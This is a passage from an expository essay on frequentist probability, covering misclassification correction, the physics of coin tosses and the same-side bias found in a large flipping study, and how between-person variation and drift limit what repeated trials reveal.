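The formula fails if $s = e$, because the recorder then reports events equally often whether or not they happen, and the record contains no information about $p$. It can also give a negative rate. In the same example, 10,000 trials should produce about 110 recorded events, with a standard deviation of about 10. The corrected rate is negative whenever fewer than 100 are recorded, which happens about one time in six. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* replaces negative estimates with zero. This makes the estimates too high on average, because it raises the negative ones and leaves the rest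 unchanged.

A more common problem is that nobody knows $s$ and $e$ exactly. If the false-alarm rate in the example were 0.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the same record would imply a true rate of 0.2 per cent, double the previous answer. Extra trials do help here, as long as they are used to check the recorder. Measuring $e$ with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 9,900 trials in which the event is known not to have happened.

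*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an East African survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3 per cent, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In another study, which compared the test with a laboratory method, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 women without HIV. Correcting for the test's errors reduces the estimate from 5.3 to 2.4 per cent, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10 per cent.

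About four fifths of that variance comes from the 32 women without HIV. If none of them had tested positive, the corrected figure would have been 5.7 per cent, and if two had, it would have been below zero. Surveying thousands more women would barely narrow the range if the false-positive rate were still estimated from only 32 people.

The correction also assumes that $s$ and $e$ were the same in the survey as in the study that measured them. A test's accuracy can vary with who performs it, the temperature and the patients' stage of infection, and taking a larger sample does not reveal such a change. Edwards and colleagues think the lack of suitable information about a test's accuracy may be the largest barrier to using the method.

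## What counts as the same experiment

The frequency definition of probability and the formulas for sampling error both assume that every trial takes place under the same conditions, so someone has to specify which conditions must stay the same.

Repeated trials of the same experiment must be allowed to differ in some conditions. In the 1990s the statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers at Harvard University build a mechanical coin flipper. A coin that the machine launched in exactly the same way landed in exactly the same way, according to TPR's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004). The Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009) reported that such a machine could produce heads every time. Under those conditions the frequency of heads is 1, however many times the coin is tossed. People get one half because the height and speed of the flip and the angle at which they catch the coin vary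 from toss to toss.

A protocol that fixes too little also fails. Diaconis told Science News that a penny spun on its edge lands tails about 80 per cent of the time, because the extra metal on the head side shifts its centre of mass slightly. A tossed penny lands tails about half the time. If the instructions say only "set the penny turning and see which side ends up", someone who tosses it in half the trials and spins it in the rest will get about 65 per cent tails. If that person keeps changing the mixture, the fraction may never settle.

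A stable frequency belongs to a protocol that fixes some conditions, called the *experimental conditions*, and leaves others free to vary. Kolmogorov made this explicit in 1933. His two rules for applying probability to the world concern a "complex of conditions" that can be repeated any number of times. His example is a coin tossed twice, so the conditions also determine what counts as one trial, in this case two tosses.

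In his essay *The Theory of Probability*, Kolmogorov takes an event to have a definite probability under conditions $S$ when its frequencies in long series of tests under $S$ roughly agree with one another. For example, the probability that an electric lamp burns for at least a given number of hours depends on its materials and on how the factory makes it. If the factory changes the filament, it changes $S$, and the old probability may no longer apply. Kolmogorov did not explain which conditions make the frequencies agree, and he wrote in 1933 that he would not discuss the matter.

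### Why a tossed coin gives one half

For coins, physics supplies much of the explanation. Mahadevan and Yong (2011), in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, describe an analysis that the mathematician Joseph Keller published in 1986. Keller's coin has no thickness, starts heads up, spins end over end, meets no air resistance and lands without bouncing. If it leaves the hand with upward speed $u$, gravity brings it back to its starting height after $2u/g$ seconds, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A coin with spin $\omega$, in radians per second, has by then turned through an angle of $2u\omega/g$. It lands heads if that angle is within a quarter turn of a whole number of turns, so the boundaries between heads and tails are

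$$\omega = \left(2n \pm \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\frac{\pi g}{2u}, \qquad n = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

On a graph of spin against upward speed, these boundaries are curves that separate alternating stripes of heads and tails. The stripe for slow tosses is wide because a coin that makes less than a quarter turn always lands heads. The stripes narrow as speed and spin increase.

An ordinary toss falls among the narrow stripes. Science News reports that a toss lasts about half a second and that the coin's rim moves at about 3 metres per second. At that speed, a coin 24 millimetres across turns about 40 times a second, or 20 times per toss. Spinning it 1.25 per cent faster adds a quarter turn, enough to bring it to the edge of the tails stripe. Tossing it about 8 millimetres higher has the same effect.

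Suppose that the number of turns varies from toss to toss along a bell curve centred on 20. The probability of heads then depends on how much it varies:

| Standard deviation of the number of turns | As a share of 20 turns | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.988 |
| 0.25 | 1.25% | 0.685 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.505 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.500 |

With a variation of one turn, the probability of heads differs from one half by less than two parts in a billion. The exact shape of the curve hardly matters, because each heads stripe is half a turn wide and lies next to a tails stripe of the same width. If the curve's height changes little over one turn, nearly equal numbers of tosses fall in the two stripes. Henri Poincaré had treated roulette in a similar way, and mathematicians call the approach the *method of arbitrary functions* because almost any smooth function can be used to describe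 how the launches vary. For a fixed spread of launches in Keller's model, the probability is exactly one half only in the limit of infinite speed and spin, but the table shows how quickly it approaches that value.

This helps frequentists explain why frequencies are stable, a question that Steeger's approximate version leaves open. The launches themselves can lack a stable frequency. If the tosser's thumb tires and the average falls from 20 turns to 15 over a day, no single distribution describes the number of turns. The frequency of heads still remains one half as long as the number of turns in each toss varies smoothly by about a turn, whatever happened on earlier tosses.

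The method still needs an assumption about the launches. Math Tourist's *Coin Toss Randomness* (2021) describes Keller's result as half of the initial conditions leading to heads. This describes areas on a graph, and it gives a probability only if we also assume that people's launches spread smoothly over the graph. Vervoort quotes von Mises's maxim "Probability in, probability out". Smoothness is a much weaker assumption than "heads has probability one half", but it is of the same kind as the one typicality frequentists make about the initial state of the universe. The mechanical flipper violates the smoothness assumption, and so can a skilled person. Keller told Science News that some people can throw a coin so that it only wobbles but seems to turn over.

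The answer can depend heavily on how the free conditions vary. John von Neumann, asked how thick a coin must be to land on its edge one time in three, is said to have answered 0.354 of its diameter. Mahadevan and Yong show that this is correct if every orientation in space is equally likely. But a coin that spins end over end can pass only through the orientations on a circle, and then the thickness should be $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.577, of the diameter. Their experiments with thick coins agreed with 0.577. A coin with von Neumann's proportions, tossed end over end, would land on its edge only about 22 per cent of the time. Both calculations are sound, but the instruction "toss the coin at random" is too vague to determine which one applies.

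### The wobble

People do not toss coins perfectly end over end. The thumb usually also makes the coin spin slightly, like a frisbee, so it wobbles in flight. In *Dynamical Bias in the Coin Toss* (2007), Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery concluded that a wobbling coin tends to land with the same side up as when it was tossed.

In Bayesian Spectacles' *Why Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Side They Started*, the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers admits that he found this tendency counterintuitive, because a coin cannot remember how it started. He eventually had ChatGPT Pro build a simulation. The accompanying guide, Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026), explains the geometry.

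Imagine an arrow of length 1 sticking out of the face that is up at the start. In flight the coin's angular momentum, which sums up its rotation, keeps a fixed direction, and the arrow circles around that direction at a constant angle $\psi$. We can split the arrow into a part along the fixed direction, which does not change, and a part at right angles to it, which goes round. The constant part contributes $\cos^2\psi$ to the height of the arrow's tip. The circling part contributes $\sin^2\psi\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is how far round the arrow has gone. The height of the tip is therefore

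$$\cos^2\psi + \sin^2\psi\cos\theta,$$

and the starting side is up whenever this is positive. In a perfect end-over-end toss $\psi$ is 90°, the constant term is zero, and the starting side is up exactly half the time. At 60° the height is $0.25 + 0.75\cos\theta$, which is negative for only 39.2 per cent of the cycle.

If people catch the coin at a practically random point in its cycle, the probability that it lands on the side it started from equals the fraction of the cycle for which that side is up:

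$$p(\psi) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\bigl(\cot^2\psi\bigr) \qquad \text{for } 45^\circ < \psi < 135^\circ.$$

This gives 0.502 at 85°, 0.510 at 80° and 0.608 at 60°. At 45° or less the coin never turns over. Holmes told Science News that the researchers sometimes had the "complete impression" that a coin had turned over when it had not.

The formula gives the same answer for 80° and 100°, so wobbles in opposite directions do not cancel. Variation in the moment of the catch averages out to one half, as in Keller's model, but variation in the wobble does not, because every imperfect toss is more likely to land with its starting side up.

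To estimate the size of the effect, Diaconis and colleagues measured the wobble in human flips with ribbons tied to coins and with high-speed film. The 27 filmed flips gave an average predicted probability of about 0.51. That is a small sample for predicting how people in general toss coins, but counting landings instead takes much longer. Su estimates in *Are Coins Fair?* that distinguishing 51 per cent from 50 per cent takes about 250,000 tosses. Simple detection requires fewer. By the usual formula for the standard error, about 32,000 tosses would detect a bias of one percentage point 95 times in 100, at the 5 per cent level, while 250,000 would measure the bias to within about 0.2 points.

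Buffon, Pearson and Kerrich did not record which side each coin started on, so their experiments could not test the prediction. In 2009, Janet Larwood and Priscilla Ku at Berkeley made 20,000 tosses each to test it. Larwood always started with heads up and got heads 10,231 times, or 51.2 per cent. Ku always started with tails up and got tails 10,014 times, or 50.1 per cent. Larwood's result is more than three standard errors above one half and Ku's is well within one, so the evidence was ambiguous.

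### 350,757 flips

Bartoš and colleagues settled the matter in a 2025 study in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. They recruited 48 people, nearly all of whom became co-authors. Five bachelor's students, one helped by a relative, made about 15,000 coin flips each. Another 35 people attended coin-flipping marathons of up to 12 hours, and seven answered a call on Twitter.

The protocol required each person to flip in sequences of about 100, choose the starting side of the first flip at random, catch the coin in the hand, and begin each later flip from the side on which the coin had just landed. If they dropped the coin, they repeated the flip from the same side. They filmed themselves, and they swapped coins to separate the effects of coins from those of people. The protocol did not specify which of the 44 kinds of coin they used, how hard they flipped it or how much it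 wobbled.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, all flips (175,421) | 0.5001 | 0.4985 to 0.5018 |
| Same side, all flips (178,079) | 0.5077 | 0.5060 to 0.5094 |
| Same side, allowing for differences between people | 0.5098 | 0.5050 to 0.5147 |
| Same side, at the start of a person's flipping | 0.5148 | 0.5082 to 0.5220 |
| Same side, without the four most biased people | 0.5060 | 0.5043 to 0.5077 |

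All the intervals are Bayesian. The estimate that allows for differences between people has a much wider interval than the one that pools all the flips, because the 350,757 flips came from only 48 people. The estimate that allows for these differences also describes an average person, whereas the simple fraction gives more weight to people who flipped more.

Individual results ranged from 0.487 (780 same-side landings in 1,600 flips) to 0.601 (1,682 in 2,800). The standard error for 1,600 unbiased flips is 0.0125, so 0.487 is only about one standard error below one half. The standard error is smaller for 2,800 flips, and 0.601 is more than ten standard errors above one half. Thirteen people have 95 per cent intervals wholly above one half, and nobody has one wholly below. This fits the wobble model, in which no toss can favour the opposite side.

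Bartoš and colleagues estimated that the same-side bias varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.0156, which is larger than the average bias. Much of this variation comes from four people whose same-side fractions exceeded 0.53. Each of them made fewer than 4,000 flips, and without them the standard deviation drops to 0.0072. McGaw, who watched the videos, noticed that the most biased participants had visibly worse technique. McGaw also ran an experiment in which 820 people made ten flips each, and 50.9 per cent of the coins landed on the starting side. On its own this result is compatible with no bias, since its standard error is about half a percentage point.

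The bias also faded with practice, from an average of about 1.5 percentage points at the start. Roughly 10,000 flips, or ten hours of flipping, may be enough to remove nearly all of it. But among the three people who flipped the most, one person's bias went up and down, another's fell and then levelled off, and the third's held steady before falling. Practice may have made people's tosses less wobbly, but the study does not rule out other causes, such as tiredness or waning attention. The estimate of beginners' bias depends on the curve used to describe the decline. In a 2024 draft, Bartoš and colleagues used a simpler curve and estimated the starting value at 0.526 instead of 0.515.

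They had preregistered only one analysis, publishing the plan for it before they collected the data. It pooled all the flips and compared the hypothesis of a same-side bias of about one percentage point with the hypothesis of no bias. The Bayes factor was $1.76 \times 10^{17}$, meaning the data were that many times more probable under the first hypothesis than under the second. The comparison of heads with tails, the differences between people and between coins, and the effect of practice were all exploratory. The researchers noticed the differences between people after they had the data, and they looked at practice because a reviewer suggested it.

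The choice of analysis matters most for the practice effect, because Bartoš and colleagues tried several curves before settling on one. The differences between people are too large for that choice to have created them. These differences undermine an assumption of the preregistered test, which treated all 350,757 flips as independent and identically distributed. When they allowed for the differences, the Bayes factor for a same-side bias fell to 2,359, which is still very strong evidence.

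The remaining weakness is that the participants knew what the study was testing, so some could have steered their coins towards the expected result, deliberately or not. Bartoš and colleagues audited 90 randomly chosen sequences and found a similar bias when they recoded the videos, though the footage was often too poor to match individual flips. The audit could catch false records but not biased flipping. The team considers steering unlikely but suggests concealing the aim in future studies.

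### Two outcomes of the same flips

The same loose protocol gave a very stable frequency for heads and an unstable one for "same side". A short calculation explains why. Let $p$ be the probability that one person's coin lands on the side it started from. If the starting side is heads half the time and tails half the time, then

$$P(\text{heads}) = \tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

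The $p$ cancels, so the result is one half whether a person has $p = 0.6$ or no bias. Mixing 48 people whose tosses wobble to different degrees, and who improve at different rates, therefore cannot change it. The coins also made hardly any difference. The estimated standard deviation between coins in the probability of heads was 0.0018, and the evidence moderately favoured no difference at all.

Each person's bias toward the side the coin started on is zero or positive, so the biases don't cancel, and the overall same-side frequency depends on who flips the coin and for how long. If all 48 people had stopped after 1,000 flips, the overall figure would probably have been higher than 0.508, because the bias was largest at the beginning. "A person flipping a coin" therefore has no single same-side probability until the protocol specifies who flips and how much practice they have had.

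A stricter protocol can also change the frequency of heads. Larwood started every toss from the same side, and about 51.2 per cent came up heads. With a random starting side, the frequency would have been one half. Bartoš and colleagues calculate that a gambler who sees the starting side and bets a dollar on it 1,000 times would gain about 16 dollars on average. On comparable bets, a casino makes about 5 dollars from an expert blackjack player and 27 from a roulette player. Bartoš and colleagues recommend hiding the starting side when the stakes are high. This changes neither the coin nor the toss, but it puts the gambler in a series of bets in which the starting side varies freely.

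### When exact repetition still varies

With a coin, all the variation comes from conditions that the protocol leaves free. If we fixed them all, the frequency would be 0 or 1. Repetition seems to work differently in quantum physics. Vervoort gives the example of electrons prepared with their spin in an equal combination of "up" and "down" along some axis. Spin is a property with two possible values in any measurement. Physicists can prepare every electron in the same state, and a measurement along that axis still gives "up" half the time. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, there is no further condition to fix, so perfect repetition yields a stable frequency of one half and the coin machine's dilemma doesn't arise.

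A frequency still depends on the whole protocol, which includes the choice of measurement as well as the preparation of the electrons. If physicists measure electrons in that same state along a suitable axis at right angles to the first, every electron gives the same result.

Vervoort does not accept that the standard interpretation has settled the matter. He thinks that quantum events may have hidden causes, so that electrons that seem identical differ in ways nobody has found. Given Bell's theorem and the experiments that have tested it, such causes would have to act instantaneously across any distance or be correlated with the experimenters' choice of what to measure. A frequentist can stay neutral, since the count is the same whether or not hidden causes exist. The frequency belongs to fully specified conditions if there are none, but if there are, quantum experiments resemble coin tosses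 after all, and someone would have to explain why the uncontrolled conditions vary so regularly.

### Who decides that a frequency is stable

Vervoort's definition of probability includes the protocol. An experiment has three parts: an object, something that sets it going, and something that registers the result. When someone throws a die, these are the die, the throwing hand, and the table together with whoever reads the top face. For a natural event, such as the decay of an atomic nucleus, the environment replaces the hand and the table. An outcome has a probability, with precision $\delta$, if people can repeat the experiment under stated conditions and the outcome's frequency settles to within $\delta$ of a constant value. The probability is the frequency in a series long enough for that precision.

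If any part of the experiment changes, the probability may change too. If the thrower always sets the die down with the ace on top, the ace has a probability of 1. Glue on the table may make one face more likely. If the die slowly evaporates from one side during the throws, the frequencies don't settle, so the outcomes have no probability under this definition.

The definition also handles cases where two people seem to assign different probabilities to the same event. Suppose one person waits for a die to stop, while another has a camera that photographs it a microsecond earlier. The probability of a six is 1/6 for the first person and 0 or 1 for the second. Vervoort says they are running different experiments because they register the result differently. Someone who takes probabilities to be degrees of belief would say instead that the two people know different things, but Vervoort says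 a robot with no beliefs could carry out either experiment. Similarly, a being that could fix every detail of a throw would get only probabilities of 0 and 1, and both its probabilities and ours would be correct.

Vervoort's best example of how hard it can be to find suitable conditions comes from fluid mechanics. Physicists can make a film of oil vibrate vertically so that small droplets of oil bounce on it and begin to "walk" across the surface. When they repeat the experiment and count how often a droplet passes through a given region, the frequencies settle. But this happens only if the frequency and strength of the vibration, the size of the droplet, the thickness of the oils and the shape of the bath all lie within precise ranges. Outside those ranges, the droplet moves erratically or the film absorbs it. Even a slight draught can change the probabilities. Vervoort thinks it took the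 researchers weeks, months or possibly years to find the right conditions, and that a newcomer might try for weeks and conclude that the droplets had no stable frequencies.

For some things, there may be no repeatable conditions that give stable frequencies. The number of patients on a hospital ward varies unpredictably, but a new vaccine can change its frequencies before anyone has counted for long enough to measure them. Vervoort calls such ratios "quasi-probabilities". They may help a manager plan staffing, but the theory of probability does not reliably apply to them. In 1983 Kolmogorov similarly distinguished randomness in a wide sense, which need not follow any statistical law, from the narrower kind that probability theory studies.

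The main objection is that somebody has to choose $\delta$. In the 350,757 flips, the same-side frequency was about 0.515 at first and later close to 0.50. If $\delta$ is 0.01, both values are close enough to 0.508 for the outcome to have a probability, but if $\delta$ is 0.002, neither is, and the outcome has none. Vervoort accepts that what counts as a reasonable precision is an "(inter-)subjective matter" that depends on the field and on how people will use the number. He replies that all measurement in physics has limited precision, and nobody concludes from this that magnetic fields are subjective.

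The comparison answers part of the objection. Two people who choose different tolerances can still agree about every flip in the record, so the choice doesn't make the frequency a matter of opinion. But physicists don't usually think that a magnetic field's existence depends on the tolerance, whereas on Vervoort's definition a probability's existence can. He can define an exact probability as the value reached when $\delta$ shrinks to zero and the number of trials grows without limit. That works for an idealised die, but not for a person whose flipping improves with practice, unless the protocol holds their skill constant.

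Vervoort counts conditions as identical in so far as they produce a stable distribution of results. This would make the hypothesis that frequencies settle true by definition, and so even harder to refute. In practice, researchers can write down a protocol, give it to other people, and see whether they get the same frequencies. Bartoš and colleagues did this with 48 people and 44 kinds of coin. The frequency of heads agreed from coin to coin, but how often a coin landed on the side it started on differed from person to person, although everyone had followed the same instructions.

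## When trials are not quite alike

The 48 people in the coin study had slightly different probabilities of landing a coin on the side it started from. An estimate of the probability for people in general, based on their flips, can be wrong for two reasons. Some of the 48 may have had lucky runs, which more flips will even out. The group may also have included people whose tosses wobble more than usual, and more flips by the same people won't remove that error.

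### The floor under the error

Suppose that each series of trials has its own probability $p$, which varies from series to series around a mean $\mu$. In the coin study, a series is all the flips that one person made. Within a series the trials are independent and share the same $p$. The *intraclass correlation*, $\rho$, compares the variance of $p$ with the largest value that variance could have, $\mu(1-\mu)$:

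$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

If every series has the same $p$, then $\rho$ is 0. If every series is all heads or all tails, as with a coin whose later tosses always repeat the first, $\rho$ is 1. $\rho$ is also the correlation between any two trials in the same series, which explains the name.

The fraction $f_n$ in a series of $n$ trials can miss $\mu$ because it misses $p$, and because $p$ itself misses $\mu$. The gap between $f_n$ and $p$ has variance $p(1-p)/n$. Over all series, $p(1-p)$ averages $\mu(1-\mu) - \mathrm{Var}(p)$, because the average of $p^2$ is $\mu^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)$. By the definition of $\rho$, that equals $\mu(1-\mu)(1-\rho)$. The gap between $p$ and $\mu$ has variance $\mu(1-\mu)\rho$. The two gaps are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

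$$\mathrm{Var}(f_n) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)(1-\rho)}{n} + \mu(1-\mu)\rho = \mu(1-\mu)\left[\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\right].$$

As $n$ grows, the variance falls towards a floor of $\mu(1-\mu)\rho$. This floor is the variance of $p$, so it does not depend on the shape of the spread. Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, give a simple case in which $p$ is equally likely to be $\mu + \delta$ or $\mu - \delta$, which makes the floor $\delta^2$.

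The law of large numbers still holds for each person's flips, so someone who flipped forever would learn their own $p$ exactly. But that $p$ is only one draw from the spread of $p$ among people.

The formula also gives an *effective number* of trials. If $n_e$ trials each come from a different series, their fraction has variance $\mu(1-\mu)/n_e$. Setting this equal to the variance above gives

$$n_e = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

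which can never exceed $1/\rho$. In the coin study the same-side probability had a standard deviation of 0.0156 between people and a mean of 0.5098, so $\rho = 0.0156^2/(0.5098 \times 0.4902)$, or about 0.001.

| Flips by one person | Flips by different people that tell as much about $\mu$ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 507 |
| 15,000 | 961 |
| Endless | about 1,030 |

The 95 per cent interval for an average person extended about 0.005 on either side of the estimate. Even if all 48 people had made unlimited flips, the margin would still have been about 0.0044. With 480 people making 100 flips each, it would have been 0.0047 after only 48,000 flips, but the estimate would have been for beginners, whose bias is larger.

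The value of $\rho$ is uncertain. Without the four most biased people, the standard deviation is 0.0072, and the limit rises from about 1,030 flips to about 4,800.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, separate the same two sources of error. *Repeatability* is the agreement between results when the same people repeat a measurement with the same equipment. *Reproducibility* is the agreement when different people, places or equipment are involved. Metrologists measure both by variances, which are small when agreement is good:

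$$\sigma_R^2 = \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_L^2.$$

Here $\sigma_r^2$ is the repeatability variance, $\sigma_L^2$ is the variance between laboratories, and $\sigma_R^2$ is the reproducibility variance. When each laboratory reports the fraction from $n$ trials, $\sigma_r^2$ is the term in the earlier formula that shrinks with $n$, and $\sigma_L^2$ is the floor. For same-side landings, with each person in the role of a laboratory, the standard deviations are:

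| Flips per person | Repeatability | Between people | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0158 | 0.0156 | 0.0222 |
| 10,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0156 | 0.0164 |

A person who makes two sets of 10,000 flips will see the fractions agree closely and may conclude that the measurement is accurate to within half a percentage point. A second person's fraction will often differ from the first person's by three times that. The scatter within one laboratory's results is therefore a poor guide to how far another laboratory's result will be from them.

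A small reproducibility variance does not guarantee a correct answer, because laboratories that all use a test with the same false-alarm rate can agree on a figure that is several times too high.

A *chi-squared test* checks whether several series vary more than sampling error would explain. If series $i$ has $n_i$ trials and fraction $f_i$, and $\bar f$ is the fraction in all the series together, then

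$$X^2 = \sum_i \frac{n_i (f_i - \bar f)^2}{\bar f(1-\bar f)}.$$

When $k$ series share one probability, $X^2$ averages $k-1$. For two series it exceeds 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time.

In Larwood and Ku's 40,000 tosses, each person's same-side fraction differs from the combined fraction of 0.5061 by 0.0054, so $X^2$ is 4.7. If their probabilities were the same, a value at least this large would occur about 3 per cent of the time. Subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance gives a standard deviation of about 0.007 between their probabilities, but this estimate is very rough because it is based on only two people.

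The test does not identify the cause of the difference. Larwood and Ku started from opposite sides, so a coin slightly biased towards heads would have raised Larwood's same-side fraction and lowered Ku's. Short series also weaken the test. With 100 flips per person, the sampling error of 0.05 would hide differences of the size that Bartoš and colleagues found unless a great many people took part.

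### Replication studies

Buzbas and Devezer apply the variance floor to experiments that scientists repeat to check a published result. They define a result's *replicability rate* as the limiting fraction of exact replications that obtain it, much as a hypothetical frequentist would define its probability. An exact replication differs from the original experiment only in its random sample. In practice, replications also differ in their participants, equipment and procedures, partly because theories seldom specify these things. Buzbas and Devezer treat $\rho$ partly as a measure of how much a theory leaves unspecified.

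They compare two models. In the *benchmark model*, which produces the floor, all replications share one rate, drawn once from a spread of possible rates. In the *operational model*, each experiment draws its own rate. They liken the benchmark model to taking many readings from one thermometer, which may run hot or cold no matter how often someone reads it. The operational model with one result per experiment is like reading many thermometers once each.

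Under the benchmark model, even very different results are hard to tell apart. If one result has a mean rate of 0.8 and another has a mean rate of 0.2, the observed fraction in 50 exact replications will usually be between 0.70 and 0.90 for the first and between 0.10 and 0.30 for the second. If $\rho$ is 0.15, the ranges widen to 0.46–1.00 and 0–0.54, and they overlap.

The best-known case is the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which in 2015 reported that 36 per cent of 100 published results replicated. At an assumed $\rho$ of 0.10, Buzbas and Devezer calculate that the 100 replications are equivalent to about nine exact ones. The 274 replications in a later project would be equivalent to about ten.

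Buzbas and Devezer say that actual replication projects follow the operational model, so these figures don't describe them. Under that model the variance of the observed fraction is $\mu(1-\mu)/n$, whatever $\rho$ is. The floor disappears because each new experiment draws a new rate. If the 100 experiments were independent, 36 per cent is an estimate of the average rate in the pool of results they came from, with an ordinary standard error of about five percentage points. The floor returns if the experiments share something that affects them all, such as a badly worded questionnaire.

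Their objection to what that average means is stronger. The average combines results from different fields and methods, so it may not describe any particular result. A low figure also doesn't show whether the literature contains many false findings or many true but small effects.

Replication projects usually get one yes-or-no verdict from each experiment, and such verdicts cannot reveal $\rho$. Suppose every laboratory has a 50 per cent chance of replicating a result. Now suppose instead that half of all laboratories always replicate it and the other half never do. A laboratory picked at random has an even chance of success in both cases, so the verdicts from 100 laboratories would look like 100 tosses of a fair coin either way. Two exact runs in each laboratory would distinguish the cases, because the pairs of verdicts would agree half the time in the first and always in the second. In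 general, two verdicts from one laboratory agree with probability

$$1 - 2\mu(1-\mu)(1-\rho),$$

which depends on $\rho$.

Recruiting more participants does not bring the laboratories' rates closer together. Suppose the true effect varies from laboratory to laboratory, and a laboratory counts as replicating the result if its estimated effect is positive. In one of Buzbas and Devezer's examples, the average true effect equals the standard error of each experiment, and the standard deviation of the true effects between laboratories is half as large, which gives $\rho = 0.10$. As samples grow, sampling error shrinks towards zero and the sign of each laboratory's estimate comes to depend only on its own true effect, so $\rho$ approaches 1.

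Buzbas and Devezer also reanalysed Many Labs 4, in which 17 laboratories tried to replicate a 1994 experiment. In the original, American students who had written about their own death later preferred a pro-American essayist more strongly than did students who had written about watching television. One laboratory replicated the finding, and seven found an effect in the expected direction. From the spread of the estimated effects, Buzbas and Devezer estimated $\rho$ at 0.37. Under the benchmark model, the 17 laboratories would be equivalent to about 2.4 exact replications. They conclude that nobody can infer the true replicability rate from these data.

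The 0.37 is probably too high, because Buzbas and Devezer acknowledge that their calculation ignores the noise in each laboratory's estimate. The 17 estimated effects had a standard deviation of 0.25, in units of the variation between individuals. With an average of 93 participants per laboratory, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.21. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.14, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.2. A chi-squared test on the 17 effects gives about 23, below the 26.3 needed to reject equal effects at the 5 per cent level.

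In an earlier reanalysis, *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues separated the noise from the differences between laboratories by fitting a model to individual participants' answers. The data from the 17 laboratories were about 2.3 times as probable if all of them had the same effect as if the effects varied. That is weak evidence, but the analysis favoured equal effects under all 45 combinations of rules for excluding participants and laboratories. When they changed their prior assumptions, only 2 of 180 analyses favoured differences. Surveys of other coordinated replications in psychology have also found little sign of large differences between laboratories, although most of these projects could easily have missed small ones.

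Many Labs 4 also tested whether a stricter protocol makes results more alike. Seven of the 17 laboratories followed instructions from the original researchers, and ten worked from the published description. Buzbas and Devezer estimate $\rho$ at 0.25 for the first group and 0.41 for the second, but these estimates are so uncertain that the true order could be the reverse. According to the Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4*, neither group replicated the original effect, so the project could not test whether the original researchers' advice helped to reproduce it.

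In *Q&A with Berna Devezer*, an interview published in August 2026, Devezer said that informal comments on the paper had raised "valid questions about our model" and that revisions were under way. The paper's mathematics is sound, but its conclusion that replicability rates cannot separate good results from bad ones depends heavily on applying the benchmark model to projects that do not follow it. The paper also advises that scientists learn more from the sizes of effects, and from repeated runs in the same laboratory, than from a single yes-or-no result, and this holds under either model.

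### Drift

The probability can also change within a series. Suppose a lamp factory changes its filament halfway through the year, and the share of lamps that fail early rises from 1 to 5 per cent. If output is steady, 3 per cent of the year's lamps fail early, but the probability of early failure is not 3 per cent on any day.

The total does not show this. Poisson extended the law of large numbers to independent trials with changing probabilities and found that the observed fraction settles near the average of those probabilities. These changes do not increase the sampling error either. For the lamps, the average of $p(1-p)$ is 0.0287, slightly less than the 0.0291 for a constant failure rate of 3 per cent.

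Anyone who wants to detect drift has to use the order of the trials. A simple test compares the fractions in the first and second halves of the record, $f_1$ and $f_2$. If the overall fraction is $f$ and nothing has changed,

$$z = \frac{f_2 - f_1}{\sqrt{4f(1-f)/n}}$$

lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95 per cent of the time. Kerrich's coin landed heads 2,533 times in the first 5,000 tosses and 2,534 times in the next 5,000, so $z$ is 0.02. This is about as close to no change as a record can get, but it does not exclude a small drift. With 10,000 tosses, the test would miss a shift of two percentage points between the halves about half the time. It would also miss a probability that rose and then fell back symmetrically.

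The *Allan variance* gives a fuller picture. The physicist David Allan introduced it in the 1960s to study the stability of atomic clocks. To calculate it for a record of trials, split the record into consecutive blocks of $\tau$ trials and find the fraction in each block. Then take half the average squared difference between neighbouring blocks:

$$\sigma_A^2(\tau) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl\langle (f_{j+1} - f_j)^2 \bigr\rangle.$$

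The angle brackets mean the average over all neighbouring pairs. Halving makes the result equal to the ordinary variance of a block's fraction, $p(1-p)/\tau$, when the trials are independent and $p$ is constant. If $p$ instead changes by a small amount $d$ at each trial, neighbouring blocks also differ by $d\tau$, so

$$\sigma_A^2(\tau) \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\tau} + \frac{d^2\tau^2}{2}.$$

Longer blocks reduce the sampling error but increase the effect of drift. The sum is smallest when $\tau^3 = p(1-p)/d^2$. For example, imagine an electronic generator of random bits whose probability of producing a 1 is near one half but rises by one percentage point per million bits. Its Allan deviation, the square root of the Allan variance, is:

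| Bits per block | Allan deviation |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0050 |
| 100,000 | 0.0017 |
| 136,000 | 0.0017 (the minimum) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0071 |

For this generator, averaging over blocks longer than about 136,000 bits makes the averages of neighbouring blocks agree less well. The ordinary standard error does not reflect this. After ten million bits, the standard error would be 0.00016, although the probability would have moved by 0.1.

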